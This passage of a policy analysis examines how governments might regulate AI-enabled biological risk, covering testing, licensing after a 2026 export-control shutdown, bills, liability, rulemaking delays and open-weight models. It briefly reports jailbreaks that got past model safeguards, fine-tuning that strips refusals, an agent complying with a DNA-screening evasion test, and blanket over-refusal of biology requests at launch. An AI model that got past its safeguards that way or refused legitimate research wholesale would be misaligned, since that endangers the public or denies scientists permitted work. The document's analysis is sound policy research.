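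CAISI has shown it can measure capability without a developer's help, at least for models that anyone can download. In May 2026 it judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the leading models, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Testing closed models for biological danger also requires access to versions without safeguards, and staff who understand both virology and AI.

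Congress could make these tests compulsory, but their effectiveness would depend on the agency responsible for them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that, under one proposal for mandatory testing, CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every major release.

### Licensing, and the events of June 2026

Licensing requires a company to show the government that a model is safe enough before releasing it, rather than letting the company release it unless the government intervenes. Losing permission to sell would also hurt a company far more than most fines.

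A government can also license the company itself. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed requiring AI companies worth at least $1 billion to get Congress's approval to operate and to renew it every ten years. Their executives would certify compliance each quarter under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

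The United States came close to licensing in 2026 without passing a law. On June 2, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that criticised burdensome regulation but told agencies to find ways to examine advanced models. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency had 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities, and would also decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

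Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department instead used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and its more restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

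The reported reason for the controls was a hacking risk rather than a biological one. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to perform cybersecurity tasks it should have refused. Anthropic replied that other available models could already perform such tasks, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. An anonymous White House official said the controls were a last resort after officials had begged the company for hours to work with them.

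National Law Review reports that the order came in an unpublished letter. A second letter on June 26 exempted "certain trusted partners". On July 1 Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide, while Mythos returned only for approved American organisations. According to the commerce secretary, Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The government negotiated these terms in private, so the next company has no clear guide to what it must do.

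Other developers seem to have drawn their own conclusions. OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks before releasing it more widely. De Mooy (2026) suggests in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that companies probably cooperated because resisting would have been worse for them. The Center for American Progress says in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it.

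In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. That description fits reasonably well, because a company may legally decline to take part but has seen the government switch off a competitor's best product within hours. Outsiders didn't know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

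The episode gives only limited support to either side on biological risk. The government acted quickly and the company obeyed, which shows that the state can stop a release. But the executive order's threshold measures hacking ability, so a model could fall below it and still help someone make a pathogen.

### Three bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major bills that would replace this improvised system with one set out in law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

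| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Stage | Introduced in July; Trahan has since revised it | Introduced on December 3 | Discussion draft |
| Safety standard | No binding federal standard | The government must approve each advanced model before release | Models must meet standards set by the government |
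| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main sanction | The government can block a dangerous model | No release without approval | Blocked releases, civil penalties and liability for some harms |

FRONTIER builds on the disclosure laws. As introduced in July, it would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, submit to outside audits and report serious incidents, according to *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The commerce secretary could suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties, WLRN reports. Trahan's November revision would leave stronger state laws in force and require more incident reporting, but her Republican co-author had not signed on to the changes, according to *November 2026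 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

On biology, FRONTIER has the same gap as SB 53. A developer could adopt a weak threshold for biological danger, comply with it and pass its audit. The government could step in only once the danger looked imminent, which is hard to show for a model that might help an unknown person months later. MONITOR would close much of that gap because the regulator could withhold approval.

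Of the three bills, SAFE would give the government the most to do. Government staff would test models before a company used them internally and again before release, so they could find a dangerous ability before anyone outside the company had access. SAFE is also the only one of the three with a sponsor from each party. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes the bill as a minimum that states may exceed. Hashim and colleagues judge it the strongest of the three but consider its delay a serious flaw, because most of its measures, apart from emergency powers, would start only after 18 months.

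### Liability and insurance

Liability would let governments influence developers without approving each model. Under SAFE, developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That rule seems to fit an AI agent that hacks a company by itself better than a chatbot that helps a terrorist. In the second case, the terrorist does the harm by releasing the pathogen, and a court might decide that the model took no action against anyone.

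Senate negotiators have considered a broader approach that combines a general duty of care for AI companies with a federal power to block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their September draft would also have overridden state AI laws. Under a duty of care, a victim would normally have to show that the company failed to take reasonable precautions. A developer that released a capable model without a biological classifier might struggle to defend that decision, now that several competitors use one. The duty could therefore make good industry practice a legal minimum, but only after a successful lawsuit.

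Whether liability deters anyone depends on how the law is written. The Institute for Security and Technology says that liability for severe harms would attach consequences to a developer's other obligations, but that the blueprint it examined stated this only as a principle. Lawmakers would still have to decide what a victim must prove, whether following an approved safety plan protects a company, and who pays when the damage exceeds the company's assets.

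Compulsory insurance is one answer to the last of these. An insurer that has to pay for accidents would inspect the developer, charge more for weak safeguards and perhaps refuse to cover a reckless company. But one company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover. In the earlier example, a $1 billion safeguard halves the 0.2% yearly chance of an $8 trillion pandemic. That would cut the expected payout on a $20 billion policy from $40 million to $20 million a year, so the insurer could offer the developer a discount of only about $20 million for buying the safeguard.

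A government could cover losses above $20 billion and charge developers according to the risk. In the example, the charge would be about $16 billion a year without the safeguard and $8 billion with it, so the developer would buy the safeguard. However, officials would have to estimate the probability of a pandemic to set the charge. The highest figure in Righetti's range for the yearly risk with AI assistance would justify a charge almost ninety times as large as the lowest. Insurance works better for smaller accidents, where insurers can learn from claims and the cover can pay for most of the damage.

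### Objections to giving the state this power

Governments may know too little to use these tools well. Developers know their own models best, and a testing agency has to compete with their salaries to hire from the same small group of specialists. If it can't hire enough of them, it will either delay safe models or approve dangerous ones. Gottheimer's bill protects companies against delay by letting them release a model if the NSA misses its deadline, usually 30 days with a possible extension of 30 more. That is fair to the companies, but it would allow the release of an unexamined model whenever the agency was short of staff.

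The shortage looks more manageable given how few models would need testing. The Institute for Security and Technology puts the number of leading developers at roughly five. If each released four major models a year and one team needed 30 days to examine each model, the work would occupy fewer than two teams full-time. Several specialist teams would be expensive for a testing agency, but their cost would be trivial compared with the expected cost of a pandemic. Keeping those specialists would be harder, though Congress could help by letting the agency pay more than normal government salaries.

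A government may also misuse the power to block a model. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration able to cut off a company's revenue could extract concessions unrelated to safety, including over a model's outputs. The June episode gives this worry some support, because the administration was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk in March. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the action an arbitrary form of licensing imposed after release, although it agreed with Anthropic that the government should be able to block unsafe models.

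Supporters of legislation can reply that the power already exists, so the choice is whether to set rules for its use. Just Security argues that a mandatory licensing scheme would need a basis in statute and that courts would quickly block a scheme that lacked one. The Atlantic Council likewise wants Congress to create a clear public process that future administrations would have to follow. De Mooy suggests borrowing from older export rules, which published the strength of encryption that needed a licence but kept the government's assessment methods secret. For biology, officials could publish the level of AI ability that triggers a review and the deadline for a decision, but keep the test questions secret. A court could hear appeals in private where necessary.

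This reply to the objection about secrecy is persuasive, but it is weaker on political pressure, because an official can follow every published step and still be harsher on a company the president dislikes. Independent testers and reports to Congress would make such bias easier to detect, though they wouldn't prevent it.

Large companies might also capture the regulator or write the rules to suit themselves. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and said it arguably made a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is under existing law. Six weeks later Amodei published a tougher outline, with compulsory risk assessments and government power to block unsafe models. Whatever the reason for the change, relying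 on one company's draft is risky, even if that company says it wants regulation.

Strict rules can also protect large companies if small competitors can't afford to comply. FRONTIER partly avoids this by exempting developers below its computing threshold and adjusting audits to a company's size. But any exemption could leave a dangerous model uncovered. A specialised biological tool may need little computing power to train and still add to the danger, which is a good reason to define some covered models by their training data, as Bloomfield and colleagues proposed.

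Finally, restrictions on AI models can hold back research. When Anthropic suspended Fable and Mythos in June because of a problem with hacking, every scientist using them lost access. A licensing agency may also be too cautious, because the public will blame it for an outbreak but will probably never learn that its caution delayed a vaccine by a year. The Computer & Communications Industry Association makes a broader economic argument, estimating that a single national standard overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

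Private control also hinders research. When Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests at Fable's launch, scientists had no public body to appeal to. A regulator could set limits on wrongful blocks as well as on dangerous answers, and require developers to give qualified laboratories access. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a narrow scope, fast review and a presumption of openness, which together would keep most research outside the system.

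### Auditors licensed by the state

Some lawmakers want to avoid choosing between self-regulation and a large government agency. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, Trahan argues that the federal government can't verify every model itself and shouldn't try. Under Trahan's proposal, the government would accredit private organisations to work inside the leading developers, assess their safety practices, and call in federal or state enforcers when a company falls short.

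Under FRONTIER, a new under secretary of commerce could license these organisations. Supporters expect them to adapt faster than legislation. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes the idea, wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. OpenAI backs the bill, and Anthropic and Microsoft have suggested similar ideas, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

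Competition among auditors can also lower standards. If a developer chooses and pays its auditor, an auditor that finds too many problems may lose the contract to a more lenient one. The regulator could instead assign auditors, pay them from a levy on all developers, and revoke the licence of any auditor that misses obvious dangers. Its own staff could also repeat some audits from time to time, without telling auditors in advance which ones.

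An auditor's report changes little unless somebody has to act on it. Miranda Bogen, who leads AI governance work at the Center for Democracy & Technology, says outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools. A law would have to specify what happens after a failed audit, such as a deadline for fixing the problems and a fine or blocked release if the company misses it.

The secrecy of some biological tests also limits how much the government can delegate. A private auditor can check whether a classifier is running, how often it misses test requests and whether staff follow up on warnings, but tests that use classified weapons information need staff with security clearances, and few private organisations have them. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that, with so few leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by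 a new industry of private assessors. A sensible division would leave routine audits to licensed firms and the most sensitive biological tests to the state.

The administration's task force on superintelligence has given leading developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report, though Congress has not yet passed a law on who may license those auditors or what they must check.

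## How long governments take to make binding rules

Even if Congress passed one of the three bills tomorrow, developers wouldn't know exactly what they had to do about biology until the Commerce Department wrote the detailed requirements. American agencies usually take years to do that. The delay matters because the argument for relying on private actors depends on the possibility that the danger will arrive before the rules do.

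### From statute to enforceable rule

If Congress told the department to set minimum biological safeguards for AI models, officials would begin by gathering evidence, comparing options and estimating costs and benefits, including the effects on small businesses. This can be slow even when nobody objects. Officials at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, said they need at least a year just to design a survey of companies and get White House approval for it. Their estimate appears in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

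The draft would then go to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the part of the White House that reviews significant rules. The office has 90 days to review it, with possible extensions. Its reviews averaged 50 days between 1994 and 2011, according to ACUS, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. *A note on rule reviews at OMB*, from the free-market think tank CEI, puts the typical review at about two and a half months. Of the 12 reviewed rules examined in GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), ten changed as a result, five of them in the regulatory text itself.

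After the review, the department would publish its proposal and invite public comment. It would then have to consider the comments, revise the draft, send it back to the White House and publish the final version. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) explains that a rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, or 60 days if it is a major rule, such as one that affects the economy by $100 million or more a year.

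Even a finished rule may not survive. Companies can sue, and a court can strike down a rule it finds arbitrary or unlawful. After OSHA lost two court cases over its first benzene standards, it took seven years to issue a permanent one. Congress can also cancel a rule, as it did with an OSHA ergonomics standard that had taken more than eight years to make.

### How long the steps take

For its 2009 study, GAO randomly chose 16 significant rules from four agencies and found that they had taken just over four years on average, and that the slowest had taken nearly 14 years. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) describes a study in which Public Citizen, a consumer group, found a shorter average for economically significant rules across the government. The table gives both sets of results and GAO's 2012 figure for OSHA.

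| Rules | Average time from start to final rule |
|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission (4 rules) | Just over 1 year |
| Department of Transportation (4 rules) | Just over 3 years |
| Environmental Protection Agency (4 rules) | 5½ years |
| Food and Drug Administration (4 rules) | 7 years |
| OSHA (58 standards, 1981–2010) | 7 years 9 months |
| Economically significant rules, all agencies | About 2½ years |

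The studies measure from different starting points, which probably explains some of the gap between their results. Public Citizen counted from the day an agency first listed a rule on its public agenda, whereas GAO's 2009 study used the agencies' estimates of when work began. GAO also warned that its 16 rules did not represent all rulemaking.

OSHA's rulemaking times are a poor guide to how long AI rules would take, because OSHA has to show that a standard is technically and economically feasible in every industry affected, often by visiting workplaces whose owners can turn its staff away. An AI regulator would deal with roughly five leading developers. The closest match in GAO's 2009 sample may be a rule on human space flight, which took just under two years and also covered a new industry with few companies. But officials told GAO that complex or novel subjects take longer. Two to four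 years seems a reasonable guess for a first rule on biological safeguards, unless Congress sets a deadline.

Two 50-day White House reviews would take up only about 7% of a four-year process. In GAO's sample, agencies took an average of about 2.6 years to reach a proposal and another 1.6 years to finish the rule. The government could therefore save the most time by gathering evidence before Congress acts, for instance by having its AI testers measure how well existing classifiers work and what they cost.

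### Timetables of the AI laws

The next table shows how long the main AI laws took to move from introduction to effect.

| Law and duty | Introduced | Adopted | Applies from | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |
| EU AI Act: first bans | April 2021 | May 2024 | February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
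| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| EU AI Act: stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 | May 2024 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems in products | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

The EU took three years to pass its AI law. The first bans cover practices such as social scoring, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. High-risk systems include those that employers use to sort job applications. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. The European Parliament agreed so that technical standards and other support would be ready first, InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ συμφώνησε σε απλούστερους κανόνες για το AI Act* (2026) reports. The EU adopted the change on June 29, 2026, seven months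 after the proposal and about five weeks before the old deadline, according to Pala's *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (2026).

Joerg Heidrich, an IT lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, thought the original date had been practically impossible to meet. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, is more critical, arguing that the EU gave itself more time without fixing the law's excessive demands.

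The postponement did not change the duties that matter most for biological weapons, which fall on the developers of general-purpose models. Those duties have applied since August 2025, although the EU's AI Office could not impose fines for breaches until a year later. The Commission's 2021 proposal didn't include them. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, during the negotiations, and legislators then added a chapter on general-purpose models. If the EU had finished the law in 18 months, it would not have covered the systems that now worry biosecurity experts.

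California moved much faster. SB 53 gained its main disclosure duties only in July 2025, and they became binding about six months later. Six months slightly understates the time California took, because its legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. Counting from the introduction of that bill, the state took almost two years.

Both state laws were quick partly because legislators wrote the main duties into the statutes and left developers to write their own safety frameworks. No agency had to decide first what counts as an adequate biological safeguard. Congress could do the same, but developers could then comply by writing weak frameworks.

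### Comparison with the pace of AI

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the evaluator METR, reports that the length of task AI models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. Length is measured by the time a skilled person would need, and a model counts as able to complete a task if it succeeds half the time. Most of the tasks involve software.

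At that rate, the length of tasks that models can manage would double 6.7 times during a 24-month rulemaking, an increase of roughly a hundredfold. The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours, so they would reach 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work. The trend should not be extrapolated over the 93 months that an average OSHA standard takes, because it would imply an increase by a factor of about 60 million.

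The trend may also be slower than that. In January, METR (2026) put the long-run doubling time at 196 days, or about thirteenfold growth over two years. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work. He says OpenAI's internal figures grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

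Comparing these numbers shows how quickly an agency's evidence can go out of date, but none of them measures biological ability or risk. A model that can program for a month won't necessarily help anyone grow a virus, and better software doesn't make cells grow faster. If an agency had begun a two-year rulemaking in August 2025, when the laboratory trial of novices ended, its final rule in August 2027 would rely on results from models that were at least two years old.

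More developers may also build dangerously capable systems while the agency is writing its rule. Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between leading American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He uses this to argue against sacrificing safety rules for a lead that won't last. It also means that a rule drafted in consultation with a handful of companies could have to work for many more by the time it is finished.

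The wording of a rule affects how long it stays effective. A rule that covers only models above a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations will miss more dangerous models each time developers find a way to get the same ability from less computing. A rule that requires blocking a given share of dangerous requests in an independent test can stay the same while the testers update the questions.

In the earlier hypothetical example, the law averted more risk than the private safeguards only if the danger lasted more than three times as long as the law took to arrive. If the law took two and a half years, Public Citizen's average, the danger would have to last more than seven and a half years. If it took four years, the average in GAO's 2009 sample, the danger would have to last more than 12 years. Neither average includes the time Congress needs to pass the statute.

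### Fast governments and slow companies

Governments can act within days when they treat a danger as immediate, as the Commerce Department did when it used export controls against Anthropic's models in June 2026. They can also write rules quickly in an emergency. GAO counted 55 major rules that agencies issued in response to COVID-19 without first publishing a proposal.

Speed can make a rule easier to overturn. Before the pandemic, OSHA had not issued an emergency standard since 1983, because it found the necessary evidence too hard to assemble. In November 2021 it issued one requiring large employers to have their workers vaccinated or tested. The Supreme Court blocked the standard in January 2022, and OSHA withdrew it the same month. A court also threw out the quickest of the 58 standards in GAO's study, an update to exposure limits for hazardous substances that took 15 months through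 the ordinary process.

Companies can be slow too. Anthropic took 20 months to go from its first written policy to working protections, only slightly less time than the government took to make the space flight rule. Its pledge to pause development lasted less than two and a half years. By contrast, an agency that wants to repeal an ordinary rule generally has to go through proposal and comment again and justify the change in court. The procedures that delay a rule therefore also make it harder to repeal, but they don't protect it completely. When the White House changes parties, the new administration usually tells agencies to delay and reconsider the previous administration's last rules.

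### Whether early rules would have been premature

A slow process gives regulators time to learn whether a danger is real. *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats*, a 2024 article from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argued that it would have been a mistake to base rules on experts' 2023 warnings that chatbots could make bioterrorism far easier. Some experts had called for a ban on open-source language models. By early 2024, RAND had concluded that the models of the time did not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group, and OpenAI had found that GPT-4 gave at most mild uplift. ITIF thought the early proposals would have stifled innovation without solving the real biosecurity problems, and preferred to strengthen biosafety rules that apply whatever technology people use.

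ITIF was probably right about the models of 2023, but later evidence weakened its case for waiting. The 2025 laboratory trial still gives ITIF some support. By then, however, models were already outperforming expert virologists on written questions, and Anthropic now reports significant uplift from Fable 5, launched in June 2026.

The time it takes to make a rule also weakens the argument. If an agency had begun work in January 2024 and taken the two and a half years that Public Citizen found, it would have finished in about July 2026, a month after Fable's launch. If an agency waits for conclusive evidence before it starts, its rule will take effect years after the evidence arrives.

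ITIF's warning is more convincing about what a rule should contain than about when to begin regulating. A ban on open-source models in 2023 would have imposed its full burden immediately, when those models added little danger. Requiring developers to test new models, and to add safeguards once a model crosses a threshold, would have burdened them little while their models were weak.

### Ways to shorten the delay

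An agency can issue an interim final rule, which binds companies as soon as the agency publishes it, and take comments afterwards. To do this, it normally has to show good cause, meaning the usual procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. GAO found 116 major interim final rules between January 2013 and January 2025. Agencies cited good cause for about 71% of them and asked for comments afterwards on nearly all.

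In GAO's 2009 sample, skipping the stage between proposal and final rule would have saved about 1.6 years on average. But companies and scientists would be unable to point out mistakes until the rule already bound them. A court may also reject the agency's reason for hurrying, which would be hard to prove because the evidence on AI and biology is mixed. Congress can remove this legal risk by passing a statute that requires an interim rule, as it did for dangerous pathogens after the anthrax letters of 2001.

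A law can also set the goal and leave the technical details to a standards body. Independent experts began drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in September 2024 and finished in July 2025, much faster than most American rules are made. But delegating the details can also cause delays. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems largely because the technical standards weren't ready.

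Delegated standards get less public scrutiny, and the companies they will bind often help write them. They can also become outdated. When Congress created OSHA, it told the agency to adopt existing industry standards within two years, without asking for public comment. OSHA used about 200 of them, and the vast majority of the resulting requirements have never changed, even though machinery has changed over the decades since.

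Governments can also attach conditions to the money they spend. American law exempts rules about grants and contracts from the usual notice-and-comment requirement, so federal agencies could quickly refuse to buy AI models from any developer that fails an independent test of its biological safeguards. The public would get little say in the conditions, and a new president could drop them just as quickly. The conditions also wouldn't bind a developer that doesn't want government business, and such a developer may well be the careless one. The United States used funding conditions for DNA screening and missed its own deadline for revising them.

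Deadlines seem to speed up ordinary rules. Congress or the courts set timetables for nine of the 58 OSHA standards, and those nine took 55 months on average, compared with about 100 for the rest. The deadlines may not explain the whole difference, since Congress also exempted at least three of the nine from some procedures and may have singled out the most urgent hazards. Deadlines also leave less time to check the evidence, and a rushed rule is easier to challenge in court.

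Congress can also set dates for reviewing existing rules. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency told GAO that their duty to review certain air pollution standards regularly had made it easier to set standards, whereas OSHA has no such duty. For AI, a review every year or two would let the regulator begin with an imperfect rule and correct it as tests improve. But companies could use each review to lobby for weaker safeguards, and they would have less reason to invest in a safeguard that the regulator might soon drop. If the rule also expired unless the regulator renewed it, one missed deadline would remove the protection. Congress can avoid that by keeping the old rule in force until the regulator replaces it.

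## Open-weight models and models made abroad

Even a rule passed in time binds only companies within the government's jurisdiction, and many of the best open-weight models come from China. Once a developer in any country publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), no company or regulator can control who runs it.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot monitor people who run private copies or ban them from using the model, and an attacker has no reason to install a safety classifier on a private copy. The model is still trained to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can remove those refusals. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes removing them as often easy. If the developer later discovers a weakness, it cannot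 fix the copies people already have.

A developer that keeps its model's weights closed can strengthen safeguards after release, as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro shows. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 398 high-risk biology questions, which a model should refuse for ordinary users, and 144 harmless ones. Gemini refused 45.5% of the high-risk questions in the first run and 73.5% in the second, on July 2, when checks outside the model had begun blocking requests. It still answered nearly all the harmless questions. If Google had published the weights before the change, every copy would have stayed at the old level. Control also lets a company loosen its safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 67.2% of the high-risk questions in the first run and 52.3% in the second.

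### How far open models trail closed ones

CAISI estimates how far an open-weight model lags by finding a closed model with similar results and comparing their release dates. CAISI (2026) did this for the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) did it for a model that Z.ai, also Chinese, published in June. AISI made similar comparisons for hacking.

| Open-weight model | Ability | Closed model it resembled | Approximate lag | Tester |
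|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | GPT-5 | 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | General | GPT-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 months | AISI |

For most of 2025, AISI measured a lag of six to ten months in hacking. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro only about two months behind in general ability, but DeepSeek chose the benchmarks. CAISI's estimate is more trustworthy because CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks in advance and included tests no developer could have seen.

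Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many months open models lag behind closed ones in biology. *BioStudyBench* (2026) gave eight models 25 tasks based on biomedical studies that appeared after the models' training data ended. Working from memory, the open models passed an average of 26% of the tasks and the closed models 40%. With the data and analysis tools, the averages rose to 70% and 89%. The best open model, GLM 5.3, then passed 81%, more than the 75% passed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. The other three closed models each passed at least 93%.

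The lead of closed models matters less for questions that open models already answer better than specialists. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the American company Reflection compared its first open-weight model, released in November 2026, with 12 other open models. On the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test, GLM-5.2 scored 56.4%, while human experts scored 21.1%. On the companion test about human pathogens, all 13 models scored between 48% and 61%, while experts scored 31%. Good answers don't guarantee good laboratory work, however, as the laboratory trial of 2025 illustrates.

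These lags give a rough idea of when models with dangerous abilities will be available to download. GPT-5, the model that V4 Pro resembled, came out a few months after Claude Opus 4, the first model to get Anthropic's stricter protections. So by spring 2026 anyone could probably download a model with at least the general ability of Opus 4. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so a lag of four to eight months would put an open equivalent between October 2026 and February 2027.

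That window could easily be wrong, because biology may not follow the general trend. AISI also warns that its measurements don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026.

### The 94% and 8% figures

Comparisons of Chinese and American models often quote two figures from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models in the evaluation.

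*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the harmful answers in this test covered phishing and malware, among other things. NIST's summary gives no separate figure for biology. The comparison also does not neatly separate open models from closed ones, because the American models in the wider evaluation included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. For any open model, the result also understates what a determined person could get, because someone who can retrain a model does not need to trick it.

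Marshall and colleagues provide better evidence on biology. The most cautious closed model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused 96.4% of the high-risk questions, while the most cautious open one, the larger version of gpt-oss, refused 47.1%. DeepSeek's V3.1 refused 5.6%. An attacker using V3.1 alone could get answers to 379 of the 398 questions, and adding five more models would raise that only to 388. This closely matches the earlier example, in which the weakest of five models determined how much help an attacker got. But the benchmark doesn't test whether answers are correct, so the most permissive model may not be the most useful to an attacker.

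CAISI found that GLM-5.2, a newer Chinese model, answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models it tested, but still much more often than the American ones.

### What open developers test and disclose

Z.ai reported no safeguard results when it released GLM-5.2. Reflection published far more about Beam, including its refusal rates, its scores on several biology tests and a small trial with people. Beam refused 64.6% of BioTIER's high-risk questions, all of which a model should refuse, and answered 97.2% of the harmless ones. Its refusal rate on the high-risk questions was the second highest among the 13 open models, and ten of the others refused 35.9% or less.

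These numbers depend on the grader. Reflection measured 61.3% for the larger gpt-oss, whereas Marshall and colleagues had measured 47.1% on the same questions with different graders. A model that refuses questions in a chat may still comply when it works as an agent. Beam never refused when it worked as an agent on a test of evading DNA screening, although it performed worse than most of the other models.

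For the trial, Reflection recruited 20 people without scientific training and gave them five hours to write a plan for recreating a historical pandemic virus. Half could use only Beam and half only Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Nobody did any laboratory work. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, and one Kimi user scored 56.

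Reflection concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The trial can't support that conclusion, because it had no comparison group using only the internet, and ten people per model are too few to rule out rare successes. An average near zero also offers limited reassurance, since one capable attacker could be enough to cause a catastrophe. One user's score of 56 may reflect luck or unusual ability, and a larger trial could help to tell which.

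Reflection rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning it doesn't materially expand the threat compared with similar open models. This standard makes sense for a single release, because withholding Beam would not remove similar models such as Kimi from the internet, but it works badly as a rule for the whole industry. If each new model were 5% more helpful to an attacker than the best one available, every developer could call its own contribution small, yet ten releases would increase the available help by 63%. Somebody has to set a limit that doesn't change with each release, and no single developer has much reason to do so.

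### Filtering, staged release and withholding

Removing dangerous material from the training data is the most promising safeguard for an open-weight model, because further training can't uncover knowledge that the model never had. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, leaving out text relevant to biological threats, and then tried to teach them the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of such text. They withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after the main training, and filtering did not weaken their unrelated abilities.

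The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a request, however, so an AI agent that can search the web may recover part of what the filter removed. A model like Beam, which has about 70 times as many parameters, is also more likely to work out the missing facts itself. The experiment did not show that filtered models would resist a well-funded state, which could assemble more data and train for longer.

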